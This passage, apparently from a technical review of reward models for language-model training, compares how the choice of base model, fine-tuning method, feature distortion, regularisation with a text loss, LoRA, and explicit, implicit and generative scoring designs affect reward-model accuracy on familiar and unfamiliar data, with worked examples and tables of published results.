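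### What a reward model inherits from its language model

The T5 models all had the same design and learned from the same source of text. In practice, developers choose between language models from different companies, and those models differ much more. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten high-ranking public reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings varied widely. Two of the reward models came from the same developer and had learned from the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom".

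*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was a general pattern. The study used standard psychological word lists for agency (words such as "success" and "freedom") and communion ("love", "family") and varied the question in 54 ways. When the question asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The underlying language models' probabilities for these words differed in the same direction, even before instruction tuning.

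The researchers trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, using identical data and settings to rule out differences in fine-tuning. On 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with different amounts of data, it took about 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap. Even with that much data, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both.

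These results fit the toy example. Few preference pairs depend on whether love is greater than freedom, so the labels do little to determine how the reward model ranks them, and the ranking comes from the pretrained model. Christian and colleagues argue that the effect goes beyond ordinary variation between seeds because it recurs across model versions and sizes. But one-word answers are unlike the text that reward models normally score. Llama and Gemma also differ in more than their pretraining data, so the experiments do not show which difference causes the effect.

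The language model that a reward model is fine-tuned from also affects which skills it has. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, in which a reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four. They fine-tuned reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same preference data. The best Qwen-based model averaged 73.3% and the best Llama-based one 72.8%, but the Qwen-based model scored higher on mathematics (71.6% to 61.7%) and the Llama-based one scored higher on safety (89.6% to 79.8%).

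Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models using the same recipe in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. The reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 93.9% on ordinary chat pairs, and the one built on the instruction-tuned version scored 95.3%. On difficult chat pairs they scored 53.7% and 68.2%, and on safety 64.7% and 84.6%. Testing only on ordinary chat would have made the two look almost interchangeable.

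Reward models also slightly favour text written by the language model they were fine-tuned from. Malik and colleagues used reward models to score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models with the same base model ranked answers from that model, or a close relative of it, higher than the other groups did. This held whichever preference data the reward models were trained on.

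### Correctness against length in real reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like the toy example. For each of a set of school maths questions, they took a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it was padded, but none of the five they tested did. An older one, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were about the same length, but usually preferred the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and gave correct answers lower scores when they were longer.

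The language model can't be the whole explanation, because the newer models' developers had curated their data to remove a preference for length and apparently overcorrected. All five models had another fault, preferring a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with an admission of uncertainty. A fault that appears in every model looks more like a structural problem than a result of underspecification, though similar pretraining could also produce it.

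Unusual test inputs can also make reward models look worse than they are. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on moral comparisons, presenting each item as the response to the same yes/no question. The models scored between 0.42 and 0.59, close to chance. With an instruction that matched the task, they scored between 0.69 and 0.79.

### When the higher-scoring reward model trains the worse policy

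*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points to several studies in which more accurate reward models did not produce better policies. Malik and colleagues found a case of this when they trained a policy against 17 reward models. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model developed from Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Nine reward models built on Tulu models, with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69, raised that average to around 60. Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had higher benchmark scores, between 69 and 73, but raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

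Tulu and Llama Instruct share the same pretraining, so in this case the difference came from later training. The three Llama-based reward models were also the best of all 17 at choosing among 16 answers from the starting policy, so the trouble appeared only when reinforcement learning began to change that policy's answers. The result was the same with a second strength of KL penalty, but the experiments covered only one policy.

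Overfitting does not explain the result. At a high learning rate, training a Tulu-based reward model for three passes through the data instead of one lowered its benchmark score from 55.6 to 49.8, as overfitting would, but the policy's score barely changed (60.2 against 60.7). Eight of the study's eighteen best reward models had trained for two passes, which weakens the general case for stopping after one.

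## Does fine-tuning damage what the language model already represents?

Most of what a reward model can tell about unfamiliar text comes from pretraining, because even several hundred thousand preference pairs cover very little of what people write. Fine-tuning can damage some of this knowledge, because gradients passing through the scalar head change the backbone while the head is still learning which directions in the backbone's vector h go with good answers. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan et al., 2022) calls this damage feature distortion. The backbone's features change most for inputs like the training data, and the head adapts to the changed features, so it gives inaccurate scores to inputs whose features changed less.

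### How a random head distorts features

The score is r = u · h, so its gradient with respect to h is the head u. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each training step pushes h for the chosen answer in the direction of u and h for the rejected answer in the opposite direction, with both pushes scaled by 1 − σ(margin). At the start of training, the margins are close to zero, so this factor is about a half for every pair. But u is still random, so the backbone gets strong pushes in arbitrary directions.

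A linear example in two dimensions, adapted from Kumar and colleagues, shows what this can do. Suppose an answer has two properties, its accuracy about history (x₁) and its accuracy about chemistry (x₂). The backbone combines them into one feature and the head multiplies that feature by v:

r = v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Pretraining has produced b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the correct score is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so a head of v = 2 on the pretrained feature would be perfect. The training data contain only history answers, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a target score of 2. (The example uses squared error instead of preference pairs, to keep the algebra short.)

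Write e = 2 − v·b₁ for the remaining error. Gradient descent changes v in proportion to e·b₁ and b₁ in proportion to e·v. It never changes b₂, because x₂ is zero in all the training data. It follows that v² and b₁² change at the same rate, so with small steps b₁² − v² stays constant until training ends at v·b₁ = 2. The result depends on where the head started:

| Starting head | Final head v | Final b₁ | Final b₂ | Score for accurate history (target 2) | Score for accurate chemistry (target 2) |
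|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| −1.5 | −1.65 | −1.21 | 1 | 2 | −1.65 |
| 2 (trained first) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

All three models fit the training data perfectly. When the head starts at zero, b₁ grows, so the head needs to grow less to fit the training data and ends up too small for chemistry. When the head starts at −1.5, training reverses the sign of b₁ instead of the head's, and the model penalises accurate chemistry. A starting value of −1.5 is extreme, since real heads start with small values.

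The last row shows the remedy that Kumar and colleagues propose, which is to train the head alone with the backbone frozen, then unfreeze everything and continue training. In the example, the head reaches 2 in the first stage and the error falls to zero, so the second stage leaves the backbone unchanged. The remedy relies on good pretrained features. If pretraining had produced b₂ = 0.5, training the head first would give accurate chemistry a score of 1.

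Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for larger linear networks. If the pretrained features are good enough and the head starts at random or at zero, the error on unfamiliar data stays above a fixed level throughout training. Early stopping therefore can't remove this error, which makes distortion different from ordinary overfitting.

### Evidence from image and text classifiers

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers, using ten pairs of training and test distributions. The averages were as follows:

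| Method | Accuracy in-distribution | Accuracy out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train the head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

One of the largest gaps was for classifiers trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Full fine-tuning reached 55.5% accuracy, training only the head reached 79.7%, and head-first training reached 80.7%. Choosing the stopping point and learning rate using the unfamiliar data, which is normally impossible, raised the overall average for full fine-tuning only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training only the head.

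Full fine-tuning was better than a frozen backbone when the unfamiliar images closely resembled the training images (92.3% against 82.7%) and when the pretrained network was weaker (71% against 66%). Both exceptions agree with the theory. Measurements of the features fit it less well. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved more, as predicted, but those of unfamiliar images moved almost 90% as far, whereas in the linear example they don't move at all. Head-first training cut both distances to about 0.001.

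For text, Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, trained classifiers from RoBERTa, a small language model, on 13 datasets. Head-first training again did better than ordinary fine-tuning, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. They give a second reason why it disturbs the backbone less. Training the head alone greatly increases its norm (its overall size), which rose from 0.8 to 31 on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. In their analysis, the backbone's contribution to a change in output grows with the square of the head's norm, while the change in the features grows only in proportion to the norm. A large head can therefore correct an output with a small change in the features.

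The larger head can also make the classifier overconfident. When Tomihari and Sato trained with LoRA on the same dataset, training the head first raised the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy from 11.9 to 18.1 percentage points. Dividing all the outputs by a constant chosen on validation data reduced the gap to 5.7 points. In a reward model, this division would not change the ranking of answers.

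Head-first training can also run too long. In *How to Prepare your Task-head for Finetuning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues argue that a head trained to convergence sends almost no gradient to the backbone, although a new task usually requires the features to adapt. The same thing happens in the last row of the linear example, where the features never change, which is ideal there only because they were already right.

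### Reward models with a frozen backbone

Learning to score answers is a bigger change of task for a language model than the models in the image experiments faced, so its pretrained features may need to change more. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested this with Gemma-2B-it, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They trained it on pairs of answers from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, and tested it on held-out pairs from the same source and on two unfamiliar datasets: HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human judgements of chatbot answers.

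With 400,000 training pairs, a frozen backbone with a trained head did worse than full training on every test set. It scored 63.8% in-distribution, 66.4% on HHH-Alignment and 69.5% on MT-Bench, against 72.1%, 73.4% and 71.2% for the plain reward model. If distortion were the main problem, the frozen version should have done better on the two unfamiliar sets. More data made little difference to its in-distribution accuracy, which was 62.2% with 8,000 pairs, 63.9% with 40,000 and 63.8% with 400,000. This suggests that the pretrained features lacked something necessary for the head to predict preferences accurately.

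The frozen version did better on an unfamiliar set only when trained on 8,000 pairs. It scored 68.8% on HHH-Alignment against 65.1% for the plain model, while the two were about level on MT-Bench (67.6% and 67.7%). Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that fine-tuning distorts what the language model already represents, but that larger datasets outweigh the distortion. The evidence is thin because HHH-Alignment has only a little over 200 pairs, so the gap amounts to about eight of them.

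A reward model with a frozen backbone can work well. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that a linear head on frozen features from a vision-language model was enough for strong reward modelling of image captions. How much the backbone has to change must depend on what it already represents and what the labels measure.

### Keeping the language-model head

Yang and colleagues let the backbone change but gave it a second job. They kept the unembedding matrix, the original language-model head, next to the new scalar head, and both read the same vectors. The training loss is

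L = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text

L_reward is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. L_text penalises the model when its language-model head gives the chosen answer a low probability. In the version that worked best,

L_text = −log σ(β · log π(y⁺|x))

where π(y⁺|x) is the probability of the whole chosen answer, β is 0.1 and α is 0.01. For an answer of ordinary length, log π is a large negative number and the expression is almost exactly −β · log π, a tenth of the usual loss for training a language model. Take an answer of 100 tokens with an average log probability of −1 per token. L_text is then 10, and after multiplication by α it adds 0.10 to a reward loss that starts at about 0.69. This term does not hold h in place. The vectors can move as long as the language-model head can still predict text from them.

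Two other versions of L_text use the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a scalar head. Both raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, but only one compares these probabilities with the original model's.

Yang and colleagues compared all three with several common remedies. A margin loss replaces the usual loss with −log σ(m − g), where m is the margin and g depends on how far apart the annotators scored the two answers. With m = 1.5 and g = 1, the loss is 0.47 instead of 0.20, so training goes on widening the margin on clear-cut pairs. Label smoothing works in the opposite direction. It treats every label as if it had a small chance ε of being wrong:

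loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

With ε = 0.1, the value used here, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2 and rises beyond it. The ensemble baseline averages the scores of three separately trained reward models. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 | MT-Bench, 400,000 | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 | MT-Bench, 40,000 |
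|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Plain reward model | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Margin loss | 72.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| DPO term | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| DPO term, no reference | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
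| Text-generation term | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

With 400,000 pairs, the text-generation term added 1.1 points in-distribution, 6.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, it added 2.7, 8.4 and 3.9 points, respectively. It did better than the ensemble in five of the six comparisons while requiring only one reward model. Margin losses and label smoothing gave small and inconsistent changes, which makes sense because both adjust how wide a margin should be without affecting which features of an answer produce it.

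#### Does the text term work by preserving features?

The chosen answers are examples of good writing, so learning to generate them might teach the backbone about quality instead of protecting what it knew. To help separate these explanations, Yang and colleagues also applied the text loss to ordinary pretraining text (web pages, papers and books), which contains no information about preferences. With 400,000 pairs, this worked just as well as using chosen answers, scoring 73.0%, 79.2% and 74.3%. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 74.5% on HHH-Alignment, half the improvement that chosen answers gave. Preservation therefore seems to explain most of the benefit when preference data are plentiful, and the chosen answers add something when preference data are scarce.

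Yang and colleagues also motivate the method theoretically, starting from a reward model that must perform well against an adversarial policy that maximizes its score minus a KL penalty. Solving for that policy and substituting it back turns the problem into the Bradley-Terry loss plus terms like those above. In the derivation, the policy depends on the reward model's scores, but the practical method replaces that policy with a separate language-model head, so the theory does not guarantee that the method works. A simpler loss from the same derivation, which only encouraged high scores for chosen answers, helped little (75.0% on HHH-Alignment with 400,000 pairs and 70.0% with 40,000).

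The regularised models also had a two-layer scalar head, while the plain one had a single layer. That doesn't seem to account for the gains, because when Yang and colleagues varied α, scores on unfamiliar data were poorer at zero, which removes the text term, and also at 0.1.

### Larger models and independent tests

With Mistral 7B and 400,000 pairs, the text-generation term with a one-layer head raised the average score on RewardBench from 76.3 to 79.5. With 40,000 pairs, it raised the score from 68.2 to 78.3. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama 3 8B on a larger dataset. The resulting model scored 87.0, against 84.7 for an existing reward model trained from the same starting point on the same data. Nearly all of that gain came from reasoning (86.4 to 92.3) and difficult chat pairs (65.1 to 67.8). They did not test models above 10 billion parameters.

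*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated the comparison with label smoothing. On Gemma 2B, the text-generation term gave much higher scores than label smoothing on HHH-Alignment (76.0% vs. 66.7%) and MT-Bench (74.9% vs. 63.6%), but a slightly lower score on RewardBench (65.0 vs. 65.8). On the newer Gemma 2 2B, its lead shrank to 5.4 points on HHH-Alignment and 2.9 on MT-Bench, but it led by 4.1 on RewardBench. The benefit is repeatable, but its size depends on the language model and the test.

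Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, which proposes a rival method. Yang and colleagues had shown that their regularised reward models kept choosing better answers under best-of-n sampling as n rose to 405, but the prompts came from the same source as the training data. When Zhang and colleagues took the prompts from a different dataset, the gold reward of the regularised model's best-of-n choices fell as n grew, although gold reward rose when they used reinforcement learning. They also found training unstable and sensitive to the weight α, because ranking answers and generating text require conflicting changes to the backbone.

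### Does LoRA prevent the damage?

LoRA may offer only limited protection for the pretrained features, even though it leaves the original weights frozen. Yang and colleagues used LoRA in all their experiments with Gemma and Mistral, and the text term still helped. Tomihari and Sato explain why the protection may be limited. In their linear analysis, one pass of LoRA training changes the model in nearly the same way as full fine-tuning, except that the part of the change passing through the backbone is scaled by a constant. On the sentence-pair dataset, LoRA moved RoBERTa's features by an average distance of 10.6, and training the head first reduced this to 4.6.

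LoRA seems to slow overfitting. When Yang and colleagues trained with LoRA, validation loss levelled off in the second pass through the data and did not improve in a third. They gave the fully fine-tuned Llama model only one pass because full fine-tuning overfits more easily. The two methods can reach similar accuracy. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared them on a classifier that detects unsafe prompts, using 15 random seeds each, and LoRA scored 84.5% against 84.1% for full fine-tuning. A better learning rate had raised LoRA's score by 1.9 points, so comparisons that use untuned settings can mislead.

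Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, compared several ways to restrain fine-tuning on 8-billion-parameter reward models. A small reward model, the teacher, learned from human labels and then labelled new pairs, and a larger one learned from the teacher's labels with LoRA. Their own method, anchoring, adds a penalty on the squared distance between the backbone's current vectors for an answer and those of a frozen copy of the original model. The table gives the larger model's accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points, after training a Llama model on a dataset called HelpSteer3:

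| Method | HelpSteer3 (in-distribution) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA (rank 16) | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Smaller LoRA matrices (rank 8) | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Averaging with the original weights | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Penalty on changes to weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Anchoring the vectors | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

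Every restraint improved accuracy on both unfamiliar datasets, and three of the five also improved it in-distribution. The weakest of the three anchoring penalties tried worked best, which agrees with the frozen-backbone result that the features have to change and shows that a light restraint is enough. Early stopping also helped, which we would not expect from the theory of distortion, so part of the problem was probably ordinary overfitting to the teacher's mistakes.

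Anchoring did not always work. An anchored Qwen model that Le and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful at the chosen setting, and changing the anchoring strength or layer did not close the gap. Much of the remaining loss on unfamiliar datasets also appeared in models trained on human labels. The datasets differ in their prompts, answers and labelling rules, and Le and colleagues do not claim that changes in the features are the only cause of the loss. Preserving the backbone cannot help when two groups of labellers have different preferences.

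## Does the way the score is read out affect generalisation?

Some reward models compute the score with a scalar head, while implicit and generative reward models use other methods. Even when all three designs start from the same backbone, train on the same preference pairs and fit the labels equally well, they can make different mistakes on unfamiliar answers.

### Three ways to compute a score

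An explicit reward model is the scalar-head design, with r(x, y) = u · h(x, y). An implicit reward model has no new head. Its score is

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the language model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started as, and β is a small positive constant. With β = 0.1, an answer whose log probability has risen from −100 to −95 during training scores 0.5.

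The formula comes from DPO. Suppose a policy maximises a reward r minus β times its KL divergence from π_ref. The best possible policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives the log ratio above plus β log Z(x). The extra term depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of every margin, as C(x) does. DPO puts the log ratio into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model directly, and the finished policy doubles as a reward model.

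A generative reward model gives its verdict as text. In the simplest version, the input is the prompt, the answer and a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability of "Yes". Other versions show two answers and ask for A or B. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, turn that verdict into a score for one answer by comparing it with a reference answer y_ref in both orders, which offsets any bias towards the first position:

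r(x, y) = ½ [π(A | x, y, y_ref) + π(B | x, y_ref, y)]

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the answer scores 0.7. A reasoning reward model writes an assessment before its verdict, so the verdict also depends on that assessment. A prompted judge is a general language model that gives verdicts without training on preference labels.

Producing a verdict without reasoning is similar to using a scalar head. Considering only the tokens A and B, the probability of A is σ((U_A − U_B) · h), where U_A and U_B are the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix and h is the final hidden state. The difference between the rows acts as a scalar head, but pretraining has already given it a meaning. Fine-tuning therefore avoids starting from a randomly initialised head, which can distort the backbone's features.

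### Implicit models lose more on unfamiliar data

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned explicit and implicit reward models from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets and tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and from five others. The two designs did about equally well on familiar data, where the explicit model was ahead in 52% of experiments, but on unfamiliar data it was ahead in over 90%. Across five out-of-distribution settings, the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. It also did worse in separate tests of prompt shift and response shift. The explicit models trained for one pass and the implicit models for two at a lower learning rate, so the readout was not the only difference between them.

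The gap also appeared in policies trained on the two models' labels. Lin and colleagues gave a DPO-trained Gemma 2B policy two more rounds of training on new answers, labelled by either the explicit or the implicit reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

### Is judging harder for a model that must also write?

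An implicit model can raise an answer's score only by making the answer more probable relative to π_ref. It therefore seems to need to learn to write correct answers, which is often harder than recognising them. Several researchers suggested that this explains its lower accuracy.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can rank answers correctly even if it almost never writes a correct one. If we multiply the starting model's probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β) and rescale all the probabilities to sum to one, every correct answer scores δ more than every incorrect one. The implicit model therefore ranks all such pairs correctly, but its total probability of writing a correct answer grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, that factor is about 148. If the starting model wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new model would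 write one at most about once in 6.7 million.

They also tested the claim on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. They trained explicit and implicit reward models, built on the small open language model Pythia 1B, on 1,000 graphs of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new graphs, the explicit models reached 98.0% accuracy and the implicit models 99.3%. When asked to produce routes, the implicit models did not generate a valid one for any graph, including those in the training set.

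### Why an implicit model depends on exact wording

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to how a single training step on one answer changes the scores of others. To simplify the algebra, they hold the backbone fixed and train only the last layer.

For an explicit model, the last layer is the head u. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the backbone's vectors for the chosen and rejected answers, η the learning rate, and g = 1 − σ(margin). One gradient step on the pair changes the head to u + ηg(h⁺ − h⁻). If some other answer has the vector h̄, its score changes by

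Δr = ηg · h̄ · (h⁺ − h⁻)

The other answer's score rises if its vector is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected one's. Its exact words affect the score only through that vector. Language models tend to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so the score of a reworded good answer should rise too.

For an implicit model, the last layer is the unembedding matrix, and the change in score is a sum over pairs of tokens. When η is small, it is approximately

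Δr = ηgβ² · [Σ ρ⁺ₖₗ (h̄ₖ · h⁺ₗ) − Σ ρ⁻ₖₗ (h̄ₖ · h⁻ₗ)]

Here k runs over the tokens of the other answer and l over those of the training answer, and each vector represents the text before the token in question. The weight ρ depends on the tokens themselves:

ρ = s − p(new token in the training context) − p(training token in the new context) + q

where s is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, and q measures how far the model's predictions in the two contexts overlap (the sum, over the vocabulary, of the products of the two probabilities).

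Suppose that in both contexts the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and "sure" 0.4, and spreads the rest thinly over other tokens. Then q is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. If the chosen answer is "yes", the weight for another "yes" is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.41, and the weight for "sure" is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.41 = −0.49. When the contexts are similar, the inner product is positive, so the chosen answer's part of the update lowers the score of "sure" even though it means the same thing as "yes". This happens because synonyms can fill the same slot and therefore compete for probability.

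#### A theorem about unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues prove how severe this problem can be when every training and test answer is a single token. They assume that the backbone is fixed, that both designs can rank all the training pairs correctly, and that gradient descent uses a small enough learning rate. The test answers are tokens that never appeared as answers in training.

Under these conditions the training loss goes to zero for both models, but the implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% throughout training. Each training pair changes only two rows of the unembedding matrix, the chosen token's and the rejected token's. The rows for unseen tokens don't change, so any two unseen answers to a prompt keep equal scores, and each tie counts as half correct.

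The explicit model's head turns towards the direction of u*, the shortest vector that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1. The theorem guarantees only that, after enough training, the model ranks correctly every test pair that u* ranks correctly. That could be all of the test pairs or none, depending on whether the backbone places good unseen answers above bad ones along u*.

#### Reworded answers

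Because real answers have many tokens and real training changes the backbone, Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters of four small language models on a simple task. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Every chosen answer expressed agreement, for instance "In my view, the answer is yes", and every rejected answer expressed disagreement. They then tested the models on answers with new wordings, such as "My response would be certainly".

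Both designs ranked the original wordings perfectly. On the new wordings, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit models fell to 2.2% on prompts from training and 1.9% on new prompts. These scores are far below chance, so the implicit models had learned to put almost every reworded pair in the wrong order, which is consistent with the negative weights in the update. The test was extreme, with 80 training prompts, eight fixed answers and 50 passes through the data.

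### Chat and maths

A larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained each on 2,000 pairs of chat answers from UltraFeedback, and separately on 1,000 pairs of maths solutions from a dataset called RewardMATH. They included a generative model that answers yes or no without reasoning. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit | Generative (yes/no) |
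|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 | 71.4 |
| Chat | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 | 66.6 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| Maths | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| Maths | Maths pairs from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 | 91.8 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 | 56.3 |

The scalar head helped when the task stayed the same but the wording changed. The clearest case is the second set of maths problems, where the implicit models trained on maths scored close to chance. Implicit models trained on chat were 73.7% accurate on those problems, so training on maths had made the models much worse at this test.

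The explicit models had no such advantage in a new domain. After training on chat, the implicit models were well ahead on RewardBench's maths pairs (73.7% against 51.3%) and on code (83.0% against 75.4%), and level on RewardMATH. After training on maths, they again led on code (74.0% against 60.4%), but both designs fell below 50% on chat, so their similar averages in the last row don't mean that either had generalised. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit models sometimes do better in a new domain. Lin and colleagues found the explicit model ahead almost everywhere, perhaps because they concentrated on chat, instructions and summaries and left code and reasoning to later work.

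These reward models had trained for five passes and ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly, so they were heavily overfit by ordinary standards. That could explain the gap of more than 10 points on familiar chat data, where Lin and colleagues found none. The pattern does not seem to depend on finer details of the setup. With Llama 3.1 8B, it held across several learning rates and values of β. It also held when Razin and colleagues removed π_ref from the implicit score, and when they gave the scalar head the average of all the token vectors instead of only the last one.

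Public scalar-head models also scored higher than a public implicit model on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models generalise across diverse preferences. Four scalar-head models averaged between 61.9 and 70.0, while the implicit model, taken from a DPO-trained Tulu model, averaged 55.4. These models also differ in training data and backbone, so the readout may account for only part of the difference.

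### Verdicts without reasoning

Wang and colleagues compared explicit and generative models with the same backbones and the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The generative models chose A or B without reasoning. The comparison also included explicit models trained with the added text-generation loss that Yang and colleagues had proposed to protect the backbone:

| Backbone | Reward model | Unified-Feedback (same source) | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
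|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Explicit | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Explicit with text loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Explicit | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Explicit with text loss | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Generative | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

The generative models scored 2.5 to 3 points lower on familiar data and about 6 points higher on RewardBench. The text loss helped the larger explicit model and hurt the smaller one on all three tests, so its benefit is less dependable than it appeared in the original experiments.

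Wang and colleagues think the generative models overfit less because their training task is harder, with two answers and an instruction in every input. But these models also read both answers side by side, while a scalar head scores each without seeing the other. The yes/no model that Razin and colleagues tested also reads one answer at a time, and after chat training it was within half a point of the explicit model on both kinds of unfamiliar data. This suggests that direct comparison may account for much of the gain. The two experiments are hard to compare, though, because one used 2,000 chat pairs and the other 400,000.

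A drawback of side-by-side comparison is that scoring a single answer requires a reference answer and two readings of both texts, and choosing the best of n answers takes n − 1 comparisons.

The full GRAM method adds a stage before training on the labels, in which the model learns to write both answers to each prompt. Together with label smoothing, this raised the 8B generative model to 85.1% on RewardBench and 85.4% on HHH-Alignment. Label smoothing alone gave 80.7% and 79.5%, so most of the gain probably came from the extra stage. That stage needed no new data, since Wang and colleagues reused the same pairs with the labels removed.

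Changing the kind of numerical head may also help. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares heads using the same data and backbone. A head that predicts separate scores for several attributes averaged 62.3 across benchmarks, one that predicts quantiles of the score averaged 64.1, and one that produces a whole distribution of scores by diffusion (gradually turning random noise into a sample) averaged 66.2.

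### Does written reasoning help?

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, trained several reward model designs from one backbone, Qwen3 4B Instruct, on about 43,000 prompts covering conversation, maths, code and safety. They measured performance on familiar data with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the model's ranking matches the labels and −1 when it reverses them. For unfamiliar data they used RM-Bench, which pairs answers that differ in small but important details and varies their style, and PPE Correctness, which contains right and wrong answers to difficult questions.

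| Reward model | Familiar data (rank correlation) | RM-Bench (%) | PPE Correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.673 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Prompted judge with reasoning | 0.497 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Trained reasoning model | 0.588 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
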